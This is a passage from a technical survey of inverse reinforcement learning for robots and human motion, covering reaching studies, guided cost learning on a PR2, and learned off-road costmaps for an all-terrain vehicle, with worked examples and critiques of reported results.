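- a "geodesic" term proportional to kinetic energy.

In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) studied two of the volunteers. They let the weights change during the movement, because people may favour speed at first and accuracy near the target. They also changed the step-size rule so that it compares joint angles and velocities with the recordings. For each posture, they learned the weights from ten of one person's trials, then predicted that person's other ten trials and all 20 of the second person's.

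With constant weights, the average joint-angle error was 10.4 degrees on the training trials and 11.5 degrees on the second person. Dividing the movement into six sections with separate weights reduced these errors to 6.4 and 7.9 degrees. Using eight sections reduced the training error further, to 5.6 degrees, but the error on the second person was slightly higher, at 8.2 degrees. Results from one unseen person are little evidence about people in general, and each posture had its own weights.

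Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then asked whether a single set of weights could serve everyone. They used 15 people, or 1,500 recorded movements, and let the weights change every two time steps. They fitted one set for each person and posture, then one for each person, and finally one for all people and postures, which they learned from 75 movements. The baseline is Berret and colleagues' constant weights. Errors are in degrees, and the last row averages the five postures:

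| Starting posture | Per person and posture | Per person | One set for all | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Average | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.7 |

Sharing weights between people barely increased the error, while sharing them between postures increased it by nearly three degrees, so differences between movements mattered more than differences between people. The study reports that the shared weights reduced error by 27.65%, based on an average of 11.17 degrees. That average seems to be a copying mistake, because the same figure is given for posture 5 with separate weights. The posture results imply a reduction of about 20%.

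The study did not hold out any person, so it doesn't show how well the shared weights predict a new person's movements. Weights that change every two steps can also encode much of the average movement directly. Neither study compares its model with the average recorded movement from each posture, a comparison that would have shown how much the optimal control model adds.

The earlier *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) reached a different conclusion about individuals. Three people each held one end of a jointed object while a robot changed its position. KKT-based learning produced models that predicted their arm movements well but differed from person to person. The two findings are compatible if people's weights can differ without much effect on their movements.

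In all three studies, the learned cost describes a human arm. None of them used it to control a robot.

### Right trajectory, wrong weights

In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) conclude that researchers should not use the original inverse KKT method on human motion, because even small errors in the recording can change the weights completely. The traditional alternative is a bilevel search, which plans a motion for each candidate set of weights and compares it with the recording. That is robust but slow. Bečanović and colleagues combine the two ideas by searching for the weights and a clean trajectory $z$ at the same time:

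$$\min_{w,\,z,\,\nu} \|z - y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_z\big[w \cdot \phi(z) + \nu \cdot h(z)\big] = 0, \quad h(z) = 0,$$

where $y$ is the recording, $h$ contains the dynamics and the target, and $\nu$ contains their multipliers. The optimality condition now applies to $z$ instead of to the noisy recording, so the learner never has to differentiate the noise.

They tested the method on a simulated two-link arm with five candidate costs and noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees on each joint. The median error in the recovered trajectory was 2.4 degrees. Learning took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for the bilevel search. The KKT conditions also hold at maxima and saddle points, so for complicated costs the method could settle on a motion that is not a minimum.

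At some noise levels, the weights were wrong even though the trajectory was right. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to candidate costs that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, because a little noise can change how the weight is divided between them. One can detect the problem by refitting with different demonstrations or starting weights and checking whether the weights change while the planned motion stays the same. In inverse KKT, a similar warning sign is a matrix $\Lambda$ for which $w^\top \Lambda w$ is almost equally small for quite different weights.

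Constraints cause a separate error. In the wall example, if the recording puts the hand at 7.9 instead of 8, the learner treats the hand as not touching the wall and sets $\lambda$ to zero. It then returns weights of 0.79 and 0.21, although the true ones may be 0.95 and 0.05. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, point out that with Gaussian noise the recording never lies exactly on the limit, so the standard method in effect ignores every inequality constraint.

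If the wall is at 8, counting readings beyond it as contact helps when the hand is recorded at 8.1 but not when it is recorded at 7.9. Rickenbach and colleagues instead replace the constraint with a penalty smoothed according to the noise. The penalty's slope is the probability that a noisy reading falls beyond the wall. For an average reading of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is 0.16, so the learner can still attribute part of the residual to the wall.

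They tested the three versions on simulated systems with a limit on one control input and noise equal to 5% of the average input. For a pendulum with true weights of 10, 5 and 7, the average error in the weights was 8.6 with the standard method, 8.5 with the simpler correction, which counts readings beyond the limit as contact, and 0.9 with the smoothed penalty. For a mass on a spring, the simpler correction did slightly better than the smoothed penalty. Bečanović and colleagues leave out inequality constraints, arguing that people rarely move near their limits. Researchers can test this assumption by checking how close their recordings come to the limits.

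A missing candidate cost is the hardest error to notice. Suppose the person on the rail stops at 8 because stretching further is uncomfortable, but the learner's cost includes only distance and effort. The learner again finds weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with no residual, and planning with them reproduces the stop at 8. The mistake shows only when the target changes. With the target at 20, the learned cost predicts a stop at 16, but the person still stops at 8.

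Bečanović and colleagues note that users of inverse KKT rarely plan with the recovered weights, even to check the fit. The 2025 and 2026 reaching studies did plan with them, but the target was always the same bar. The 2026 study found that joint acceleration dominates the cost, whereas Berret and colleagues had emphasised energy. It argues that the baseline's errors of around 15 degrees are too large to identify the cost, because many combinations would fit equally badly. Its own shared weights have an average error of 12.5 degrees, so the same doubt applies to them.

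## A PR2 robot that places dishes and pours almonds

The solvers in the reaching studies relied on a model of the arm's dynamics. A robot that slides a plate into a dish rack or pours almonds from a cup seldom has a good enough model, because the outcome depends on contact and friction. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a PR2 both tasks without such a model. The robot practised, and the learner used the recorded attempts to estimate the partition function. The robot learned to do both tasks well, but the cost it learned was reliable enough to reuse on only one.

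### Estimating an integral from samples

With a cost $c$ in place of a reward, the partition function is the integral of $e^{-c(\tau)}$ over all trajectories $\tau$. Suppose the robot draws $M$ trajectories from a distribution with a known density $q(\tau)$. Then

$$Z = \int \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\, q(\tau)\, d\tau \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Importance sampling divides by $q$ so that trajectories the sampler produces more often count for less. If it produces one kind of trajectory ten times as often as another, each of the common ones counts a tenth as much. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the estimate of $Z$ is right on average as long as $q$ is positive everywhere.

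With $N$ demonstrations, the loss to minimise is the negative log-likelihood,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $i$ runs over demonstrations and $j$ over samples. Writing $w_j = e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}/q(\tau_j)$ for the weight of a sample, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla c_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, \nabla c_\theta(\tau_j).$$

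A step against this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, mostly of those with large weights.

If a motion's cost is 0.5 times its roughness, two samples with roughness 2 and 6 have costs of 1 and 3. If the sampler's densities there are 0.1 and 0.4, the weights are $e^{-1}/0.1 = 3.68$ and $e^{-3}/0.4 = 0.12$, or about 0.97 and 0.03 after normalising. The estimated average roughness is then 2.13. If the demonstrations average 3, the gradient is $3 - 2.13 = 0.87$, so the learner penalises roughness less.

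The first sample determines almost all of this estimate. A common measure of the problem is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. Here it is $1/(0.967^2 + 0.033^2) = 1.07$, although there are two samples. If the sampler's density had been 7.4 times as high at the first sample as at the second, the weights would have been equal, giving an effective sample size of 2. In general, the best sampler has a density proportional to $e^{-c(\tau)}$. This is the maximum entropy distribution itself, which is hard to sample from and changes whenever the cost does.

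A poor sampler does much more harm in high dimensions. Each attempt by the PR2 consisted of 700 torque settings. Suppose the target distribution is a Gaussian and the sampler's only flaw is that its spread is 20% too wide in every direction. In one dimension this wastes about 5% of the samples. In 700 dimensions the losses multiply, and it takes nearly $10^{15}$ samples to match one drawn from the target itself. A robot that can make only about a hundred attempts will probably not get an accurate $Z$. At best, the learner can use the samples to find where the current cost is too low.

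### Samples from a fixed distribution

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learner can do without a model. They start from a baseline distribution $Q$ over trajectories, which a simple policy produces on the robot. Among all distributions $P$ whose features match the demonstrations within a tolerance, they choose the one with the smallest relative entropy,

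$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)},$$

which is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The solution is $P(\tau) \propto Q(\tau)\,e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}$, so the baseline serves as the reference measure. If the baseline chooses actions uniformly at random, this is the maximum entropy model again, and Snoswell and colleagues later derived both methods from one formulation. The tolerance becomes a penalty on the absolute size of each weight.

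The baseline probability of a trajectory is a product $T(\tau)\,U(\tau)$, where $T$ collects the transition probabilities and $U$ the probabilities of the actions. If the samples come from a policy $\pi$ on the same robot, their probability is $T(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)$, and the importance weight is

$$\frac{T(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{T(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}.$$

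The unknown physics cancels. What remains is the action probabilities, which the robot knows because its own policy chose the actions.

Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a slippery grid of 50 by 50 cells, sampling trajectories with uniformly random actions. After ten such trajectories, the learned reward resembled the true one, whereas a maximum entropy learner that first estimated the transition probabilities missed the reward at the goal. They also tried the method on ball-in-a-cup, a game where the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. The demonstrations were ten recorded human movements, and the method used 290 features.

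They tested the learned reward by using it to optimise new motions in a simulator, a step called re-optimisation. With 1,000 sampled trajectories used in learning, the success rate of the new motions reached 100%. The test was easy, though, because the search was local and began from seven other human recordings, altered just enough for the ball to miss, and one of the features marked whether the ball was in the cup.

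Random actions cover a grid reasonably well, but random torques will almost never put a plate in a rack, so path integral IRL samples near the demonstrations. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, made 50 noisy variations of a single optimal path for a simulated point mass. In each round they fitted the cost weights, planned the best path under them and added that path to the set. In what they called preliminary results, the estimates improved from round to round. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied path integral IRL to robot arms. They learned one cost for choosing among the many arm postures that put the hand in the same place, and another for a trajectory optimiser that plans grasping motions. Their method assumes only that the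 demonstrations are locally optimal.

Both path integral methods leave out the division by $q$, which Finn and colleagues criticise. A single action shows what goes wrong. Let the cost be $w(u-1)^2$ and let the demonstrated actions scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the right weight is 12.5. A learner that ignores $q$ fits the product $q(u)\,e^{-c(u)}$ to the demonstrations. If the sampler is a Gaussian around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the fit requires

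$$\frac{1}{0.4^2} + 2w = \frac{1}{0.2^2},$$

which gives $w = 9.4$. With a sampler as narrow as the demonstrations, $w$ is zero. The noisy copies already look like the demonstrations, so the learner finds no preference at all. Finn and colleagues saw an error in the same direction on a simulated point mass. Without the weights, the learned motion had roughly the right average but far too much variation.

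### A sampler that follows the cost

Guided cost learning improves the sampler while it learns the cost. The sampler is a controller, and after each change in the cost the method adjusts it to reduce $E_q[c(\tau)] - H(q)$, the expected cost minus the entropy. The maximum entropy distribution is $p(\tau) = e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$, so $c(\tau) = -\log p(\tau) - \log Z$, and

$$E_q[c(\tau)] - H(q) = E_q\big[\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau)\big] - \log Z = D(q\,\|\,p) - \log Z.$$

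This is smallest when $q = p$, which is the best possible sampler. Without the entropy term, the controller would collapse to a single lowest-cost motion, as it did in the point-mass test.

The loop runs as follows:

1. Fit a controller to the demonstrations, so that it follows their average with a similar amount of variation. (It can also start out random.)
2. Run the controller a few times on the robot, and add the recordings to all earlier ones. The simulated experiments used five runs per round.
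3. Update the cost with the gradient above, using small batches of demonstrations and samples.
4. Fit a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the latest runs, and use it to improve the controller under the new cost, with a limit on how far the controller may move.
5. Return to step 2. At the end, keep both the cost and the controller.

Older methods solved the whole forward problem for every candidate cost, whereas this loop takes one step of policy improvement per update. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the sampler need not be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the difference. This correction works only for trajectories that the sampler has some chance of producing. Adversarial imitation learning developed from this loop.

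The samples come from a series of controllers, so Finn and colleagues divide by the average of all the controllers' densities. Suppose a trajectory has a density of 0.01 under the controller that produced it and 0.39 under a later one. Dividing by 0.01 would give this chance outlier 20 times as much weight as dividing by the average of the two densities, 0.2.

The method also adds the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, if no sample in a small batch resembles the demonstrations, the network can keep raising the cost of the samples without changing the cost of the demonstrations, and the loss falls without limit. When the demonstrations are also in the second sum, their terms keep the loss from falling below a fixed bound. This requires a density for the demonstrations, which is unknown, so the method fits a Gaussian to them.

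In the point-mass test, this guess did little harm. The relative entropy between the learned and true distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 273 with the fitted Gaussian and 231 with the true densities. Finn and colleagues call 231 very close, but it still averages 2.3 per time step, which is the relative entropy between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about 2.1 standard deviations apart.

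### A neural cost and two penalties

The earlier sampling methods used weighted sums of features. Guided cost learning instead uses

$$c_\theta(x_t, u_t) = \|A y_t + b\|^2 + w_u \|u_t\|^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the output of a small neural network that takes measurements such as the position and velocity of the gripper. The matrix $A$, the vector $b$ and the network are learned. The weight $w_u$ on the torques is fixed, and since that penalty grows with the torque, it helps keep the partition function finite. At the start, the network passes its inputs through unchanged, so the cost begins as a simple quadratic.

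In the simulated tasks, these costs had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters and at most 40 demonstrations to learn from. Many quite different functions fit so little data. Finn and colleagues added two penalties to narrow the choice. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, the first is

$$\sum_t \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

which favours costs that change at a steady rate along a trajectory. A cost that runs 10, 8, 6, 4 has no penalty. One that runs 10, 8, 7, 3 falls by 2, 1 and 4, and has a penalty of $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$. The second penalty applies only to the demonstrations:

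$$\sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2.$$

It is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the demonstrator approaches the goal, though as printed it allows the cost to rise by up to 1 per step. A steadily falling cost suits a task that ends in a particular state, such as a plate in its slot, but would be a poor assumption for stirring a pot.

Removing the steady-rate penalty in simulation worsened results in all four settings, and a seven-jointed arm could no longer insert a peg into a hole. The other penalty helped in three of the four. When every method used a neural network cost, more samples generally did not help relative entropy IRL or path integral IRL, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution.

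### Plates and almonds

People demonstrated the real tasks by guiding the PR2's arm by hand. Finn and colleagues report 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in the main text, though their appendix gives 20 for the dishes. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, which had been the better of the two older methods in simulation. Both started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations, so relative entropy IRL didn't have to rely on random torques. Each attempt lasted five seconds.

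In the dish task, the robot held a plate and had to place it gently in a given slot. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and the robot practised at a tenth position among them. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot, unbroken. With a cost function that the researchers had written by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

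In the pouring task, the robot had to carry a cup of almonds upright to a second cup and pour them in. The second cup was in a different place in each demonstration, within a 28 by 13 centimetre area. The robot had to find this cup by camera, using two feature points that a separate network had learned to extract from the images. The score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

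| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Policy learned along with the cost | New policy from the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

Learning the cost function for placing dishes took 90 attempts on the robot, compared with 100 for relative entropy IRL. Learning the neural network cost function for pouring took 75 attempts for one cup position and 130 for the other, while relative entropy IRL took 150 for each position. These counts exclude the further attempts needed to optimise a cost function once it had been learned.

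The affine version has no network, so its cost is a quadratic function of the measurements, and its preferred tilt can change only in proportion to the other measurements. This probably explains the failure, because a pouring robot has to hold the cup level until the end and then tip it sharply.

Relative entropy IRL produces a reward but no policy, so its 10% is more comparable to the 34% than to the 84.7%. With its reward, the robot gets one or two almonds into the cup, compared with about five using the reward from guided cost learning. The policy that guided cost learning trained while learning that reward delivers about 13.

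The dish cost worked for new slots, which was easier because its inputs gave the gripper's position relative to the target slot. A correct placement therefore gave the same inputs wherever the slot was. The pouring cost's inputs gave the cup's position only indirectly, through image features, and that cost usually failed when the cup moved.

### Keeping the policy and discarding the cost

A policy learned alongside a cost function can succeed even when a new policy trained on that cost fails, because errors in the cost don't last long during learning. Suppose the network gives a cost of 5 to a proper pour and only 2 to tipping the almonds out just beside the cup, because no demonstration or sample has covered that motion yet. The policy shifts towards the lower-cost motion and produces samples of it. At equal densities, these samples get weights about 20 times as large as a proper pour's,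 so the next update raises their cost. Once learning is over, a new policy that starts from scratch can find another such error, and the cost is no longer updated to correct it.

Finn and colleagues say the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally. They suspect that practising in the new scene also matters, because it shows the learner what separates success from failure there. On the hardest tasks, rerunning the whole loop for each new scene usually worked better than reusing a finished cost. They conclude that one can still learn from demonstrations by "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function".

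This is a sensible way to get almonds into a cup, but it gives up transfer to new situations, which was Abbeel and Ng's reason for wanting a reward. The reward only helps train the policy, and every new cup position requires another 75 to 130 attempts, which take 6 to 11 minutes of motion plus the time to reset the scene. Few studies of robot arms report both numbers, and the policy's 84.7% alone would have looked like evidence of a good reward.

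### Later arms with learned rewards

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) write in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* that real-robot work of this kind is still scarce. Their two robot arms learned from camera recordings, without the demonstrator's actions, using an adversarial reward and a learned dynamics model. One arm learned to pick up and place an object. Its success rate averaged 82% over three training runs, with 50 test trials in all, but this was measured at the best checkpoints, which the researchers chose afterwards by success rate. At the final checkpoint, the rate was 68%.

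They then copied all the learned networks, including the reward, into a new task in which the object had to go the opposite way. The best checkpoints reached 94%, compared with 53% for training from scratch, although the final ones were nearly equal at 47% and 43%. The reward kept changing throughout the new task, which was necessary because a reward for placing the object on one side is wrong for the other. The comparison therefore shows that earlier learning can speed up later learning, but gives little evidence about re-optimisation.

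Another of their results is closer to the pouring problem. The robot normally replans at every step under the current reward. Early in training, replanning succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than following the learned policy alone, but once the reward had settled, the policy did better. Han and colleagues attribute the reversal to the planner, which averages its sampled plans and so deviates from the best one.

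In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) froze a learned reward, a short program, and used it to train new policies on a real arm. A language model writes candidate programs, a numerical search tunes their constants, and the method keeps the program whose output rises most consistently as five demonstrations progress through their stages. The program takes as input tracked points on the gripper and the objects, in coordinates centred on the object. The method produced a program that scores the opening of a hinged box, and the researchers reused it unchanged to train a new policy for 30 minutes in each altered scene.

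The new policies opened the box in 20 of 20 trials after it had moved by 5 centimetres in each direction, and in 19 after it had moved by 10 centimetres. They succeeded 15 times with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, 18 times with a box of a different size and appearance, and 17 times with another such box. In the same half hour, policies trained only on a success-or-failure signal never opened any of the boxes.

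That signal was also part of the learned reward, which makes the test easier than the pouring one. The program computes a potential $\phi(s)$, a score for progress, and the robot receives

$$R'(s_t, s_{t+1}) = R + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t),$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. (A further term of the same form rewards milestones.) Without discounting, the added terms sum to $\phi$ at the end of the attempt minus $\phi$ at the start, so the robot can't collect more by going back and forth. Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same as for the success signal alone. The learned part speeds up training, but it doesn't have to define the task, whereas Finn and colleagues' cost had to do both.

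In simulation, Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same inputs. On successful test runs, the network's output tracked progress slightly better than the program's, with a rank correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97. But when the tests mixed successes with near misses and random motions, the network's correlation with the true ranking was only 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program.

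## An all-terrain vehicle that learns costmaps with sampled rollouts

Crusher's learned costs came from features that engineers had designed. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) used the maximum entropy gradient to train a neural network that turns the features of each map cell into a reward. Computing that gradient requires the expected number of visits to every cell, which they calculated by value iteration on a grid. A group at Carnegie Mellon University later estimated the visits from sampled motions of a vehicle model instead, and used the resulting costmaps to drive a full-size all-terrain vehicle (ATV).

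### A correction for every cell

Let $g$ be the network, so that a cell $s$ with features $f(s)$ has the reward $g(f(s);\theta)$. Let $D^E(s)$ be the number of times the expert's path visits the cell and $D^L(s)$ the number of visits the learner expects under the current reward. The total reward of a path is the sum of visits times rewards, so the log-likelihood changes with the reward of cell $s$ at the rate $D^E(s) - D^L(s)$. The chain rule carries this back to the weights of the network:

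$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \left[D^E(s) - D^L(s)\right] \nabla_\theta\, g(f(s);\theta).$$

If $g$ is a weighted sum, its gradient is $f(s)$, and the formula becomes the familiar difference between demonstrated and expected features.

Suppose a driver follows gravel around a patch of grass, while the learner would cross the grass with probability 0.7. Each gravel cell on the route then has a difference of +0.7 and each grass cell −0.7. The update raises the reward of gravel and lowers that of grass, including in similar cells elsewhere on the map. Cells that neither path visits contribute nothing to the update, so their rewards depend on how the network extrapolates.

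Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on toy grids. In one, every cell was randomly red or blue. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the surrounding block were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine colours can express this rule. The linear maximum entropy method failed on it, but the network recovered the reward accurately. On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than a Gaussian process to do equally well.

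### MPPI step by step

Value iteration on a map is slow and usually ignores how a car steers. The ATV has a 3-metre wheelbase and can turn its wheels by at most 0.52 radians, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 5.2 metres.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) plans with a model of the vehicle and needs no derivatives of the cost, which suits a costmap with sharp edges. It works as follows:

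1. Start with a planned sequence of controls $U$, usually the previous plan shifted by one step.
2. Add random noise to it many times, giving sequences $V_1, \dots, V_K$.
3. Simulate the vehicle under each sequence. The simulated motion is called a rollout, and $J_k$ is its total cost.
4. Give each rollout a weight that falls with its cost.
5. Replace $U$ with the weighted average of the sequences, and return to step 2 if there is time.
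6. Execute the first control and replan, as in any MPC.

The weights and the average are

$$\eta_k = \frac{e^{-J_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\lambda}}, \qquad U \leftarrow \sum_k \eta_k V_k,$$

where the temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours cheap rollouts. (Versions of MPPI also charge for control effort.) With $\lambda = 20$, the value for the ATV, three rollouts with costs of 80, 100 and 120 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as the commuter's three routes. If their first steering angles are −0.2, 0 and 0.3 radians, the vehicle steers by about −0.11.

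Rollouts don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) reports sampling more than 1,000 trajectories in a control loop that runs 40 times a second. The main weakness is the short horizon. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) points out that it can make the controller very short-sighted. A vehicle may drive into a dead end because the way out lies beyond the end of every rollout.

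### Counting rollouts back onto the map

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, used MPPI to solve the forward problem during learning, as other researchers had done for highway driving. Each rollout $\tau$ has a cost of

$$J(\tau) = \sum_i C[p(x_i)] + \kappa\,\|x_T - x_g\|,$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the position at step $i$, $C$ is the learned costmap, and the last term penalises ending far from the goal $x_g$. The learner then places the rollouts on the map and adds up their visits with the weights MPPI has already computed:

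$$D^L(s) = \sum_k \eta_k\, n_k(s),$$

where $n_k(s)$ is the number of states of rollout $k$ that fall in cell $s$. If a grass cell contains two states of the cheapest rollout above, one of the middle rollout and none of the third, its count is $0.67 \times 2 + 0.24 = 1.58$. If the driver never entered the cell, the update raises its cost in proportion to that count.

The grid now stores only costs, and the motion is continuous. A straight line at 22.5 degrees is no longer 8% too long, and every rollout is a motion that the vehicle model can make. If half the weight is on rollouts that pass to the left of a tree and half on rollouts that pass to the right, averaging their control sequences may produce a path into the tree. Counting the rollouts' visits avoids this problem because the counts stay on both sides of the tree.

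The counts are still a rough estimate of the maximum entropy expectation. A 75-step plan has 150 control values, and the learner draws 2,048 rollouts around its current plan, ten times in succession. The final samples are therefore variations on one manoeuvre and can miss a quite different route entirely. Triest and colleagues found that MPPI worked better with noise that drifts gradually than with independent noise at each step, probably because independent steering errors largely cancel and leave the rollouts close together.

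### One hour of driving and 16 networks

The vehicle was a Yamaha Viking with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Software turned the scans into a map of 80 by 80 metres, centred on the vehicle, with cells half a metre wide. Each of the 25,600 cells had 12 features. Four described the height of the points in the cell, and another four gave the estimated ground level, the slope, the height of objects above the ground, and the roughness. Three described the shape of the cloud of points, and the last marked cells with no points.

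The training data was about one hour of driving, with another 15 minutes for testing. The drivers went through tall grass and bushes and down steep gravel slopes. Each example was a 7.5-second window of driving, with the last position as the goal, so drivers didn't need to aim for set destinations. Short windows also reduce the problems caused when a driver passes a tree on the longer side.

Short windows also lose some information about the driver's preferences. If a driver takes a minute to go around a swamp, each window ends at a point on the detour. The learner only has to explain the path from one such point to the next. Because that path is nearly straight, the learner can explain it without penalizing swamps.

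Networks trained on the same hour of driving can disagree about terrain that drivers seldom crossed. Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks and combined their costs with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. The value-at-risk at level $\nu$ is the value that a cost $C$ stays below with probability $\nu$, and CVaR is the average of the costs beyond it:

$$\text{CVaR}_\nu(C) = E\left[C \mid C \ge \text{VaR}_\nu(C)\right].$$

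The published integral omits the division by $1-\nu$ that makes this an average. At $\nu = 0$ the average is the ordinary mean. For negative levels, the same researchers average the lower tail, so $\nu = -0.9$ gives the mean of the lowest 10% of costs.

Suppose 14 of 16 networks assign a patch of grass a cost of 1, the other two assign it 5, and all 16 assign gravel a cost of 1.2. The mean cost of the grass is 1.5, so a risk-neutral vehicle chooses gravel. At $\nu = 0.9$ the grass has a cost of 5, and the vehicle will take a long detour to avoid it. At $\nu = -0.9$ the grass has a cost of 1, so the vehicle drives through it.

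This treats disagreement between networks as danger, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and they can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the terrain. For example, every rollout has 75 states, so adding a constant to a whole costmap doesn't change how rollouts compare, and training doesn't determine the constant. The calculation also runs separately for each cell, so it can give a path a higher cost than any of the networks does. Suppose one network gives the first cell of a two-cell path a cost of 9, another gives the second cell 9, and all other costs are 1. Keeping only the highest cost for each cell makes the path cost 18, although under any single network its cost is at most 10.

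### Most of the gain came without a deep network

To test the costmaps, Triest and colleagues planned paths from the start to the end of held-out windows and compared them with the driver's paths. They used the modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the distance from each path's points to the nearest point on the other path and takes the larger of the two averages. The baseline was an occupancy map, which gives a high cost to any cell with something tall in it.

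| Cost function | Path error |
|---|---|
| Occupancy map | 3.220 |
| Weighted sum | 1.847 |
| Weighted sum with bounded output | 1.955 |
| Neural network | 1.973 |
| Neural network with bounded output | 1.794 |

The best network reduced the error by 44%, but a weighted sum of the same 12 features achieved 96% of that reduction. The network without a bound on its output did worse than the weighted sum. Triest and colleagues call the best network's advantage over linear costs small but statistically significant. But each figure averages only three training runs, and with the published standard deviations of 0.033, a standard t-test comparing the best network's error of 1.794 with the weighted sum's 1.847 gives a p-value of about 0.12. The occupancy map was also a weak baseline for data full of people driving through tall grass.

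In the published examples, the networks' costs for grass and slopes changed with the risk setting $\nu$, whereas the costmaps from weighted sums hardly changed. Comparing path errors at $\nu = 0$ can't show whether this response to $\nu$ is useful.

Learning took 0.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.9 and 2.0 seconds for two earlier methods that ran value iteration on a grid. The 2.0-second figure comes from the earlier publication and was not measured again, so that comparison is approximate. An hour of driving sampled ten times per second gives 36,000 examples, and one pass through them takes 3 hours at 0.3 seconds each and 20 hours at 2.0 seconds.

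### Seven interventions against three or four

The field test used a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh with waypoints 50 metres apart. A safety driver took over if the ATV was about to hit an obstacle or passed a waypoint without coming within 4 metres of it. The driver then drove past the difficult spot and handed back control. Only the costmap differed between runs.

| Costmap | Autonomous distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Interventions |
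|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy map | 1,465 | 3.21 | 7 |
| Learned, $\nu = -0.9$ | 1,482 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Learned, $\nu = 0$ | 1,498 | 3.29 | 3 |
| Learned, $\nu = 0.9$ | 1,592 | 3.14 | 4 |

The paper's headline figure of 57% fewer interventions compares seven interventions with three, the best of the three learned results. If both maps led to interventions at the same rate, and interventions were independent, a split at least this favourable to the learned map would occur about 17% of the time. The three learned runs together had 11 interventions in 4.6 kilometres, against 7 in 1.5 kilometres with the other map, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Three runs with each map, at seven and three interventions per run, would have given totals of 21 and 9 and lowered the 17% to 2%.

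The intervention counts give no basis for ranking the three risk settings. They also combine dangerous situations with missed waypoints. At least one of the baseline's interventions happened because a waypoint lay in tall grass, which an occupancy map treats as an obstacle.

The vehicle's behaviour at particular places is better evidence that it had learned something about grass. With the learned maps, it cut a corner over grass about 15 centimetres high, which the baseline drove around. It detoured around a patch about 25 centimetres high only at the cautious setting. At the bold setting, it drove through taller grass to the waypoint that the baseline couldn't reach. These choices and the longer distance at $\nu = 0.9$ follow the order one would expect from the risk level.

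### A different planner on board

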